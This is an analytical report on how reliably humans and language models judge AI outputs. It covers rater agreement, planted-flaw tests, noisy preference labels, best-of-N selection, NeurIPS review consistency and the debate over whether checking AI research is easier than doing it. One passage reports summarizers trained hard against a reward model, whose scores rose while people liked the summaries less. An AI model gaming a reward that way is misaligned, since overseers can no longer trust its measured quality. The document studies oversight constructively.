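In the study by Jin and colleagues, language models acting as raters agreed with each other on about 90% to 96% of pairs, compared with 77% to 80% for people. Higher agreement doesn't show that the models judge better. Two raters who agree on 95% of pairs could each be right on 97.5% of them, but they could also each be right on only 70%, if both are wrong on the same 27.5%.

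The shared training that may make models' answers similar could also make them agree as judges. The procedure also removed some of their inconsistency by having each model judge a pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaging its scores for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The students gave one overall verdict. Swapping the order can cancel a preference for whichever response comes first, but a model that favors longer responses will favor them in both orders. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which language-model raters were sensitive to length. If all the models on a panel share this bias, adding more of them will raise confidence in the result without making it more accurate.

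### Testing judges without an answer key

When a task has no answer key, real-world outcomes may be a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a court's decision which side wrote the better brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Researchers can instead check raters against experts, but only on tasks where they can trust the experts.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike recommends planting a flaw instead. Researchers take a real request and a response to it, and a person or a language model adds a flaw to the response. Each judge receives the original or the altered version at random and tries to find the flaw. The researchers don't need to know how good the original was, because they know what changed. Judges see only one version because comparing the two would make the flaw easy to find.

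The originals are needed to identify judges who report flaws in everything. A judge who reports a serious flaw in 60% of the altered responses is detecting something if they report one in only 20% of the originals, but not if they report one in 60% of the originals too.

Saunders and colleagues used a version of this test at OpenAI. Labelers answered questions about passages of up to roughly 2,900 words by writing short summaries. An ordinary flaw might be describing a story's setting as a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game. For each question, a labeler wrote one honest summary and one with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded what the flaw was. Other labelers, who hadn't seen the passage before, then listed every problem they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms written by a language model.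 The labeler who wrote each misleading summary then checked whether the other labelers had found the intended flaw.

Labelers working alone found the problem 27% of the time, while those who saw the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The criticisms don't seem to have made people much less careful about what they accepted, because the researchers judged 71% of the problems listed with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% without it.

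The 27% figure also shows how misleading agreement can be. If every labeler had an independent 27% chance of finding each flaw, two labelers would agree about 61% of the time on whether it was there. In 88% of those agreements, both would have missed the flaw.

These labelers had no time limit and were told to look for problems, so people who only have to choose the better of two responses might miss even more. The task wasn't especially hard either. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people understand this kind of summary well and need only about 10 minutes to evaluate one.

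The main weakness of the test is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. When an audience member asked Leike whether the planted flaws in the OpenAI study were less subtle than the model's own, Leike acknowledged that people may introduce flaws that aren't difficult to find. Planted flaws could also be harder to find, since the labelers were trying to hide them and a model's accidental omission may be more obvious. Either way, people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that judges would notice a new kind of mistake by a model that knows more than they do.

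Judges might also notice the edit instead of the flaw, for example because one sentence no longer matches the style of the rest. Leike calls it an open question how much this matters in practice. Researchers could check by giving some judges a response with an equally large but harmless edit. If judges object to it as often as to the planted flaw, they are reacting to the change in style. The length experiment with the lawyers similarly changed a feature that shouldn't decide the choice by itself and measured how far their preferences moved.

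## How much can be learned from labels on which people agree only weakly?

A model can learn a lot from labels with low agreement, as long as most of the disagreement comes from careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many labels, rather than from pairs in which neither response is better.

### Averaging votes and ratings

Suppose each rater chooses the better response in 75.5% of pairs and makes mistakes independently. Two such raters agree on 63% of pairs, which was the agreement rate for Anthropic's assistant in 2022. If three raters vote on each pair, all three are right on 43% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right on 85%. A majority of five is right on 90%, and a majority of nine on 95%.

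This assumes that every pair has the same 75.5/24.5 split. Raters would also agree 63% of the time if they were unanimous on 26% of pairs and flipped coins on the other 74%. Extra votes would not improve accuracy in that case. Even if the unanimous votes were all correct, a majority vote among any number of raters would be right on those pairs and on half of the others, or 63% in total.

For numerical ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula given earlier works in the same way, because averaging divides the variance of the error by the number of ratings. A single journal reviewer has a reliability of about 0.34, so error makes up 0.66 of the variance in scores. With four reviewers, the error shrinks to 0.66 / 4 = 0.165, and reliability rises to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.165) = 0.67. The highest possible correlation with real quality, which is the square root of reliability, rises from 0.58 to 0.82. Six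 more reviewers would raise it only to 0.92. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the reviewers share, such as overrating long papers.

### Three labelers against one

In their 2020 summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of averaging on real preferences. A single labeler agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, as often as labelers agreed with each other. The majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

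By our own calculation, not the paper's, the expected rise in agreement depends on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison had the same split, 72% agreement would mean that 83% of people preferred one option and 17% the other. A majority of three labelers would then choose the favorite 92% of the time and a researcher would choose it 83% of the time, so they would agree on about 78% of comparisons. If people were instead unanimous on 44% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 56%, the majority would agree with a researcher 72% of the time, the same as a single labeler.

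The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction. It would fit exactly if, for example, 81% of comparisons split 87/13 and the other 19% split 50/50. Other mixtures would fit too, the 77% has no published margin of error, and it comes only from comparisons that several labelers happened to label. But it is good evidence that most of the disagreement was noise around an answer that labelers and researchers shared. That answer could still be wrong, since the test compares people only with other people.

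Using several labelers also helped in a separate set of comparisons, between summaries written by a small model. A single labeler agreed with a researcher 78% of the time, while a panel of at least three agreed 84% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on this kind of comparison, so the panel predicted a researcher's choice better than another researcher did.

Despite this, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. This can be sensible because of how a reward model learns from noisy labels.

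### How a model can outperform the people who trained it

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, one response in each pair invents a source and the other doesn't. A different rater judges each pair, and 755 of them choose the honest response. A reward model can't fit all 1,000 labels, because nothing in the responses explains why the other 245 raters chose differently. It fits the labels best by predicting a 75.5% chance that a rater prefers the honest response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means scoring the honest response about 1.1 points higher.

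The model picks the response with the higher score, so it chooses the honest response every time, while a single rater does so only 75.5% of the time. The model has in effect taken a majority vote across similar pairs, even though no pair had more than one label. This works only if the model can recognize what the pairs have in common. If raters share a mistake, the model will learn the mistake just as consistently.

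The summarization study provides some evidence of this effect. On the small model's summaries, two labelers agreed 68.6% of the time, while the larger reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time. The reward model also agreed with researchers 78.0% of the time, about as often as labelers did. Its lead over labelers is small enough to be chance, but it clearly wasn't much worse than a person at predicting another person's choice.

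Learning from noisy labels takes more of them. If a rater is right with probability c, each label's signal is 2c − 1 times that of a perfect rater's label, and the number of labels needed for the same precision grows roughly with 1 / (2c − 1)². When the labels are balanced and raters split in the same proportion on every pair, that factor equals 1 / κ. At 63% agreement κ is 0.26, so a developer needs nearly four times as many labels as with perfect raters.

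The same reasoning helps a developer decide how to spend a budget of 3,000 labels. If each label goes to a different pair and is right 75.5% of the time, the labels carry as much information as about 780 perfect ones. If each pair gets three labels, the 1,000 majority votes are right 85% of the time and carry as much information as about 490 perfect labels. Taking the majority loses information because it treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. Keeping all three votes avoids most of that loss, but the model still trains on fewer different responses. One label per pair is therefore often the better choice for training. Several labels per pair are worth the money for a test set, because the score means little unless each pair's label is right.

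### Does agreement between people cap a model's accuracy?

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree as the highest accuracy a model could reach. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate this way. In the paper, one model writes a grading rubric for each question, and a second model uses the rubric to score two reports. The higher-scoring report is the one the experts preferred 65.68% of the time.

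When experts agree 71.4% of the time, the best possible predictions of one expert's choice are right between 71.4% and 83% of the time, by the limits derived earlier.

The comparison is also flawed because the paper scores its model against the majority of three experts, which is less noisy than a single expert and so can be easier to predict. If every pair of reports had the same 83/17 split, a perfect model would match the majority 92% of the time. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would match it only 71.4% of the time. The paper's model could therefore be 26 percentage points below the best possible score or only 6, and the agreement rate is consistent with both. The paper's claim that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining error may be right, but it needs other evidence.

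*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) makes a similar claim about much weaker agreement. A non-expert and a professional annotation team labeled astronomy research questions with a κ of 0.17. According to the paper, this figure "caps everything". But five language models in its results agreed with the professional team at κ values from 0.17 to 0.26, so none did worse than the non-expert and some did slightly better. With two balanced labels, a κ of 0.17 between two people would allow a model to reach a κ of up to √0.17 ≈ 0.41 with one of those people.

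The paper is right that two readers who agree so little can't provide a reference for testing a model, but more readers might. If their disagreements were independent errors, the average of 20 such readers' labels would have a reliability of 0.80.

Other researchers have begun to drop the assumption that people set the upper limit. James argues that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned standard now that models sometimes match or exceed human reliability. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the best language model matched the reference labels 79.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. Reference labels are usually less noisy than one person's labels and therefore easier to match, so this doesn't show that the model was better than a person.

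### The two ceilings in TASTE

Some projects compare a model's performance with how well one person predicts the group's answer. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates its upper bound by sampling individual annotators and measuring how well they match everyone's combined answer. It warns that models may exceed the bound because it is only an estimate. A model could exceed even a perfect estimate, since the bound measures how well a typical person does and a model can be more consistent than that.

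*TASTE*, the collection of designers' preferences described earlier, gives two ceilings for predicting the majority vote of its five-person panels, 74.1% and 76.7%. The best model trained on the data reaches 61.1%. Both ceilings come from how the votes split. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and three to two on 46.6%.

The 74.1% is the share of designers who sided with the majority. The paper describes it as one designer's accuracy at predicting the other four, but the calculation counts each designer's own vote when determining the majority. When the vote is three to two, a designer on the winning side is counted as predicting correctly, even though the other four were tied. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a tie as half a correct prediction, gives 60% on the same votes.

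The paper places the model 13 points below a single designer, but on the corrected figure it is about level with one. The comparison is still imperfect, since the model predicts a majority of five and each designer predicts a majority of four. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* avoids this kind of error by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the model on the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the paper treats the result as a sign of a mistake in the procedure rather than calling the model superhuman.

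TASTE's other ceiling, 76.7%, assumes that a perfect model would be right on every unanimous or four-to-one pair and would have to guess on three-to-two pairs. Neither assumption holds. Five people flipping coins would produce a unanimous or four-to-one vote on 37.5% of pairs, so some of the lopsided votes were probably luck. Three-to-two votes are partly predictable, because they usually go to the more popular design, and the trained model was right on 60.2% of those pairs.

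With five votes per pair, we can narrow the range ourselves. If the designers voted independently, the observed splits imply that the best possible predictor would match the majority about 70% to 81% of the time. Both of TASTE's ceilings fall in this range. So the model could improve by at least 9 points, even though it already does about as well as one designer.

### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

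Im and Li (2025), cited in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), showed theoretically that a model can still learn well from moderately noisy labels if the data are well structured. Experiments test how label noise affects training in practice by deliberately corrupting labels.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated preference labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. Two raters with that error rate would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, depending on how the errors were spread. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with error-free labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend only for larger numbers of comparisons.

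*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is more pessimistic. Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's preference data after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. But the average margin by which the model scored the preferred response above the rejected one halved with about 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu argues that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious damage.

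Part of this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Randomly swapping a share f of the labels multiplies every pair's distance from 50/50 by 1 − 2f. The favored response's lead therefore halves when roughly a quarter of the labels are swapped, but it stays the favorite until half are. A model with smaller leads can still rank responses correctly. But smaller leads matter in reinforcement learning, where developers balance the reward against a penalty for changing the language model too much.

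More worryingly, Wu found that the reward model relied more on length as more labels were swapped, and that its scores still tended to follow length when the labels were pure noise. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were those with the largest leads. People disagree most on close pairs, so random swaps may understate the harm from real mistakes. But swapping the label on every close pair is harsher than ordinary disagreement, which would leave at least some of those labels right.

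How much a model can learn from noisy labels also depends on the training method. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Performance dropped quickly with the two standard methods, DPO and SimPO, as the share of flipped labels grew. Methods designed for noisy labels held up better, especially one that learns which pairs are likely to have flipped labels. A method like this can use features of a pair, such as the lengths of the responses, to estimate how reliable the label is.

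### Should developers throw disputed labels away?

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

This fits the earlier calculation, in which a label that is right 60% of the time is still worth about a sixteenth as much as one that is right 90% of the time. A label does harm on average only if it is wrong more than half the time, or if the training method gives it too much weight.

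Two papers from 2025 show that clear pairs are more useful than ambiguous ones, but neither shows that filtering out ambiguous pairs helps. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models learn more from pairs with robust preferences than from ambiguous ones. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made a growing share of pairs ambiguous, with preference shares between 40% and 60%, and the reward models became worse. The total number of pairs in these simulations stayed the same, so every added ambiguous pair replaced a clear one, whereas filtering a dataset removes ambiguous pairs without adding clear ones.

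Better evidence comes from projects that filtered real datasets and checked the result. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) dropped pairs whose label conflicted with a separately trained reward model. Language models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks, for both model families tested. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked these decisions, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With an ordinary reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

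These findings don't necessarily contradict the 2020 result. Stiennon and colleagues filtered by confidence and by each labeler's record, which mostly removes weak labels that are still right more often than wrong. The newer projects looked for labels that a second judge considered wrong, and many of their labels came from language models rather than people. One large dataset used scores from GPT-4, which can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Adding more labels from the same source won't cancel such a mistake, so removing or reversing the wrong labels can help.

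How well this kind of filtering works depends on the second judge. If that judge prefers long answers, it will discard correct labels that favor short ones, and the remaining data will look cleaner but be more biased. This is why the human check in Skywork-Reward-V2 is valuable, although people may also prefer long answers.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers also use judgments to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to the same request, a judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The gain in quality depends on how well the judge's scores track quality, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves a simple formula for it.

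Let G be an answer's true quality and P the judge's score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, we can write

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of quality that the judge can't see. Z is unrelated to P, so choosing the answer with the highest P doesn't favor high or low values of Z. The chosen answer's Z is therefore zero on average, and its expected quality is ρ times its expected score. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ, then

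expected gain = ρ × σ × E[largest of N draws from a standard bell curve].

The last term is about 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

Consider a judge as unreliable as a single journal reviewer. A reliability of 0.34 limits ρ to √0.34 = 0.58, so picking the best of 16 answers gains at most 0.58 × 1.77 = 1.03 standard deviations. The chosen answer would then be about as good as one that beats 85% of the candidates. Two such judges would agree on only about 61% of random pairs, yet one of them can find a clearly above-average answer. The table gives the largest possible gain, in standard deviations of quality:

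| Judge | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, reliability 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| Average of four such raters | 0.84 | 1.45 | 1.92 |
| Perfect judge | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Having four raters score 16 answers takes as many ratings as having one rater score 64, but it gains slightly more (1.45 against 1.37) and needs fewer answers. The single rater would need about 500 answers to match a perfect judge choosing from 16. Reddy M and Karmakar give a shortcut for this number, N raised to the power 1/ρ², which gives about 3,500, but they warn that it exaggerates the penalty at practical sizes.

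The formula is less reliable outside the bell-curve model. Reddy M and Karmakar tested it on short computer programs, where running a program reveals its true quality. A judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect judge's result when choosing among 4,096 programs. But language models judging real coding problems achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result with 32 candidates, because they were good at recognizing the best candidates even though their scores had an overall correlation with quality of only about 0.12.

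In practice, adding candidates can do harm, although the formula predicts that it always helps. In the simplest version of the program test, the judge looked only at surface features, such as which operations a program contained. The quality of its choices rose until there were about 512 candidates and then fell, while the scores it gave them kept rising. With 2,048 candidates, the average quality of its choices was 0.10, hardly better than the 0.08 of a random program, while choosing by running the programs achieved 0.83. Among so many candidates, the judge gave its highest scores to programs whose surface features happened to mislead it.

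Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained summarizers against a reward model. Light training produced summaries that people preferred. With much heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

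## What does low agreement imply about the gap between doing a task and judging it?

Leike's argument that judging is easier than doing relies partly on an agreement rate from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while judging one takes 12, three for each of four reviewers. Yet separate committees make the same decision to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time, and he says they agree 94% of the time on accepting the top-rated papers. Leike calls this an "incredibly high agreement rate" for so little effort, and much higher than the 70% to 80% among people who label answers for OpenAI.

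The comparison matters to Leike because he plans to have AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe, while people check the results. If checking took as long as doing the research, people would gain little. Leike accepts that conference reviews don't prove his point about safety research, but he asks whether critics would count it against him if reviewers agreed no more often than chance. They probably would, so it is fair to count agreement above chance in his favor. How much it counts depends on how far above chance it is.

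### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the first experiment, which they ran. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second, which produced the 77%. The figures below come from the published counts:

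| Decisions compared | Papers | Agreement | Agreement by chance | κ | One committee's picks that the other left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 74% | 61% | 0.33 | 49% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 | 51% |
| The same, without withdrawn papers | 764 | 73% | 61% | 0.31 | 51% |
| Top-rated or not, 2021 | 882 | 95% | 94% | 0.08 | 89% |

Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Cortes and Lawrence point out that at the conference's typical acceptance rate of 23.5%, two committees deciding at random would agree about 64% of the time. With that baseline, Leike's figure of 77% agreement gives a κ of 0.36, and using the actual 2021 acceptance rates gives 0.34. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the other committee had made the decisions.

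A κ of 0.34 corresponds to 67% agreement on a balanced choice between two options. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% to 77% of the time on choices where chance agreement was about 50%, so after correction for chance, the NeurIPS committees agreed less than the labelers did. The committees' average final scores in 2021 correlated at 0.586. By the earlier formula for bell-curve scores, two committees would prefer the same paper from a random pair about 70% of the time. Each committee had several reviewers who could discuss the paper, which should have made its decisions more reliable than one person's.

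The 94% is much less impressive than it sounds. It seems to come from a calculation by Beygelzimer and colleagues of what would happen if NeurIPS accepted only its top-rated papers, the "orals" and "spotlights". One committee gave these ratings to 29 papers and the other to 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 95% of papers because each left nearly all of them out. (The paper puts disagreement at 5.8%, but its own counts give 5.4%.) Committees that chose equally short lists at random would have agreed on 94%.

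The counts show that when one committee gave a paper a top rating, the other accepted it in some form 52% of the time, not the 94% that Leike's wording could also mean. For papers that a committee accepted without a top rating, the rate was 49%, so top-rated papers did hardly better with the other committee. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them, since organizers also consider how many people will find a paper interesting.

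Even the 77% may be slightly too high. It includes 118 papers counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Both committees would probably have rejected many of those papers, so the fairest figure is between 73% and 77%.

However, some disagreements were about papers that a committee considered borderline. If a near miss and a narrow acceptance count as the same decision, disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. The 16% figure isn't comparable with the chance rate above, because random committees would also disagree less under this looser rule.

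The reviews did contain information, since one committee's decision helped predict the other's. In 2021, a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimate how much reviewers' judgments have in common. Their model splits each score into the paper's shared appeal, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With harshness removed, shared appeal and personal opinion contribute about equally to the variance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two groups of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, but the 2014 committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. This may be because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their scores more alike than those of reviewers who had no contact.

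Agreement can't show that the committees chose the right papers. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers as a rough check on quality. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

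The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Papers on fashionable subjects also tend to get more citations. But the pattern is consistent with the committees' trouble agreeing on the best papers. That trouble is a bigger problem for someone trying to pick one brilliant proposal from thousands than for someone who only wants to discard the bad ones.

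### Signal, cost and results

The NeurIPS example can seem to support three claims: that judgments carry some signal, that judging work takes less effort than doing it, and that time spent judging produces better results than the same time spent doing the work.

Agreement is good evidence that judgments carry signal, in the sense that separate judges are responding to the same thing. With 882 papers, the κ of 0.34 at NeurIPS is far too high to be luck. But the judges may be responding to something other than quality, such as length or polish, as we have seen.

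Showing that reviewing takes less effort than writing requires a record of hours, and the hours are the strongest part of Leike's argument. Reviewing would take much less time than writing even if the reviews had to be highly reliable. If a conference averaged the scores of six independent committees, the reliability of the average would be about 0.89, and the reviews would take 72 hours by Leike's estimate, which is less than a tenth of the time it takes to write the paper. The estimate leaves out the organizers' time, but including it wouldn't change the conclusion much.

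However, reviewers save effort by taking a lot on trust. They usually assume that the authors ran the experiments as described and copied the numbers correctly. If reviewers had to repeat the experiments, they would lose much of that saving.

The agreement rate doesn't measure how much easier a task is to judge than to do. Two accountants who check the sum of a long column of figures will almost always agree, but each has to add up the column again, which takes as long as doing it the first time. Conversely, two concertgoers might agree only 60% of the time on which of two new symphonies is better, although both can listen to a symphony in an hour and neither could write one in a year.

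To find out whether judging gives better results than doing the task for the same effort, we would have to compare the two directly. Suppose an AI system writes four drafts of a paper at almost no cost. A laboratory could have a committee spend 12 hours on each draft and keep the best one. If the committee is as reliable as those at NeurIPS, this would improve quality by at most 0.79 standard deviations, according to the best-of-N formula. Alternatively, a researcher could pick a draft at random and spend the same 48 hours improving it. The better option depends on how much a researcher can improve a draft in 48 hours, which agreement rates between reviewers don't measure.

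Some research on language models defines the gap without this comparison. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say that a model has a generation–verification gap if the answer it selects from several of its own attempts is better, on average, than a single attempt. They find such a gap in short fiction. Small models compared their own stories in pairs and chose the one with the most wins, and a stronger model preferred the chosen stories to stories written in one try.

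This finding is useful, but under that definition, a gap exists whenever a judge chooses better than at random. The definition tests whether the judgments contain signal and doesn't compare the computation needed for judging and writing. Writing 16 stories and comparing every pair takes 16 drafts and 120 comparisons, and the model might have done just as well by using that computation to revise one story.

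### People who produce ideas and then choose among them

Research on brainstorming comes closer to comparing doing a task with judging it, because the same people produce ideas and then pick the best. In *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), groups of three students suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department. In some groups the members worked together, and in others they worked alone and the researcher pooled their ideas. The students then selected the four ideas they considered best. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility on five-point scales.

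Students who worked alone produced about 13 ideas per group that scored above average on both qualities, compared with 4 for those who worked together. But the extra good ideas made no difference to the final selection. Across all 42 groups, the chosen ideas were no better on average than the ideas they were chosen from, so the students would have done about as well by choosing at random. They were still satisfied with their choices.

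Low agreement can't explain this. A second rater scored a tenth of the ideas, and the intraclass correlations were 0.77 for originality and 0.73 for feasibility, higher than for most of the expert judgments in this report. The students' attachment to their own ideas doesn't explain it either. Another 30 students chose from lists someone else had written and did no better, even when the instructions told them to look for originality and feasibility.

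The students seem to have wanted something else. In recordings of the first experiment, many groups discussed their own complaints about particular courses and teachers. Rietzschel later told some students to select "the most creative" ideas and others to select "the best". Those asked for creative ideas chose ones more original than average, while those asked for the best chose ones less original than average. Students also agreed closely with the raters about which ideas were original, so they could recognize originality when they looked for it. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a review by Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), describes the same preference for feasible ideas over original ones.

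A student who prefers a practical fix for a bad course arguably hasn't made a mistake. But a developer who asks raters for "the better response" could get the same mismatch, and couldn't detect it from the raters' agreement or satisfaction.

*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) used a standard closer to what a company would want. Groups of four spent 30 minutes inventing products for students, such as sports equipment or dormitory furniture, and five minutes agreeing on their five best. They came up with 443 ideas. At least 20 business students rated the commercial value of each idea, and at least 44 potential customers said how likely they were to buy it.

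The groups' own rankings correlated at less than 0.2 with these outside ratings. At a correlation of 0.2, the best-of-N formula gives a gain of about 0.35 standard deviations from choosing the top-ranked of 16 ideas, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. Choosing took only a sixth as long as inventing the ideas, but it added little.

Groups may have selected ideas poorly partly because they decided together. In half the sessions, people first worked alone for ten minutes and ranked their own ideas, and these private rankings predicted the outside ratings better than the groups' rankings did. These sessions also produced about three times as many ideas, and better ones on average, but poor selection wasted much of that advantage. When Girotra and colleagues compared only the five ideas each group had chosen, the difference in commercial value between the two kinds of session was no longer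 statistically significant.

People judge better in some roles than in others. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would react to videos of new acts, and compared their predictions with the reactions of 13,248 people. Performers overestimated their own acts but judged other performers' new acts more accurately than managers did. Managers, whose job includes choosing acts, judged them no better than lay people did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*.

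Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that most of these managers had once been performers themselves, so a lack of experience probably doesn't explain their results. Berg thinks inventing things keeps people open to unusual ideas, while evaluating things encourages them to rely on what worked before. In a follow-up experiment, he had some people invent products and others write criteria for judging products. Afterwards, the inventors were more likely to pick the best of four new products. But the best product was also highly novel, so the experiment favored anyone in the mood for novelty. Inventing might not help people recognize a good conventional product.

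These experiments suggest that judging isn't simply an easier version of doing. A person can fail to recognize their own best idea minutes after having it, and practice at a task may make someone a better judge of other people's work. If AI systems do the tasks instead, the people who check the systems' output could get less of that practice.

### Is checking easier in general?

Leike also supports his argument with an analogy from computer science. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning that the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid takes one look at each row, column and box. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is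 sometimes much easier than finding one, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved this.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that judging essays or research proposals is easier than writing them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The analogy therefore supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems chosen for being easy to check.

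Wentworth offers a counterexample in which judging is harder than doing. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, since a single instruction will do. But no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replies that we can avoid the hard cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings one that is barely over six inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can ask for another whenever it isn't obvious that the one they were given will stop. Christiano thinks most people's belief that checking a task is easier than doing it comes from everyday experience, such as reviewing papers or deciding whether software is useful, rather than from theorems.

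Wentworth answers that this works badly against an opponent, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. He argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel qualified to review. Christiano responds that under the same penalty for including an error, nobody would feel qualified to write papers either. He thinks people who delegate work need a meaningful chance of catching problems, but don't need to catch them all.

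Christiano also thinks a second AI system could do much of the searching. A security hole in a large program can be extremely hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. The OpenAI study with planted flaws gives this some support, since people found more of the flaws when they had a model's criticisms. Wentworth replies that if people couldn't recognize certain flaws even after someone had pointed them out, we would rarely hear about those flaws. He mentions jury trials, where one lawyer may correctly identify the flaw in another's argument and still fail to convince the jury. Christiano suggests looking in areas where the truth eventually comes out, as it does when an attacker breaks into the software.

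Christiano's answer about the sand pile seems right for many ordinary purposes, but checkers who reject everything they can't clearly assess will also reject good work that is hard to assess. This matters little when the next attempt is likely to be clearer. It matters more when every good answer is hard to assess, and low agreement among competent judges is one sign that this may be the case. Two people checking a sudoku should agree every time. If two experts checking proposals agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, the analogy with NP doesn't apply, because they have no quick and decisive check to perform. Proposing may still be harder than judging, but we would need another reason to think so.

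### Research that nobody can test yet

How well people can judge AI safety research depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model answers honestly. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers argue about what a result means but can settle many arguments with another experiment. The third kind, conceptual research, has no such test, at least when someone has to evaluate it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and safety work such as identifying new kinds of threat or criticizing a plan that nobody can try yet.

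Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental safety research, since people have a good record of evaluating biology and physics. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking and arguing, often without resolving their disagreements. He notes that experts disagree about which existing safety research is good. A developer who wants an AI system to match the best human researchers would first have to decide whose opinion of "best" to use.

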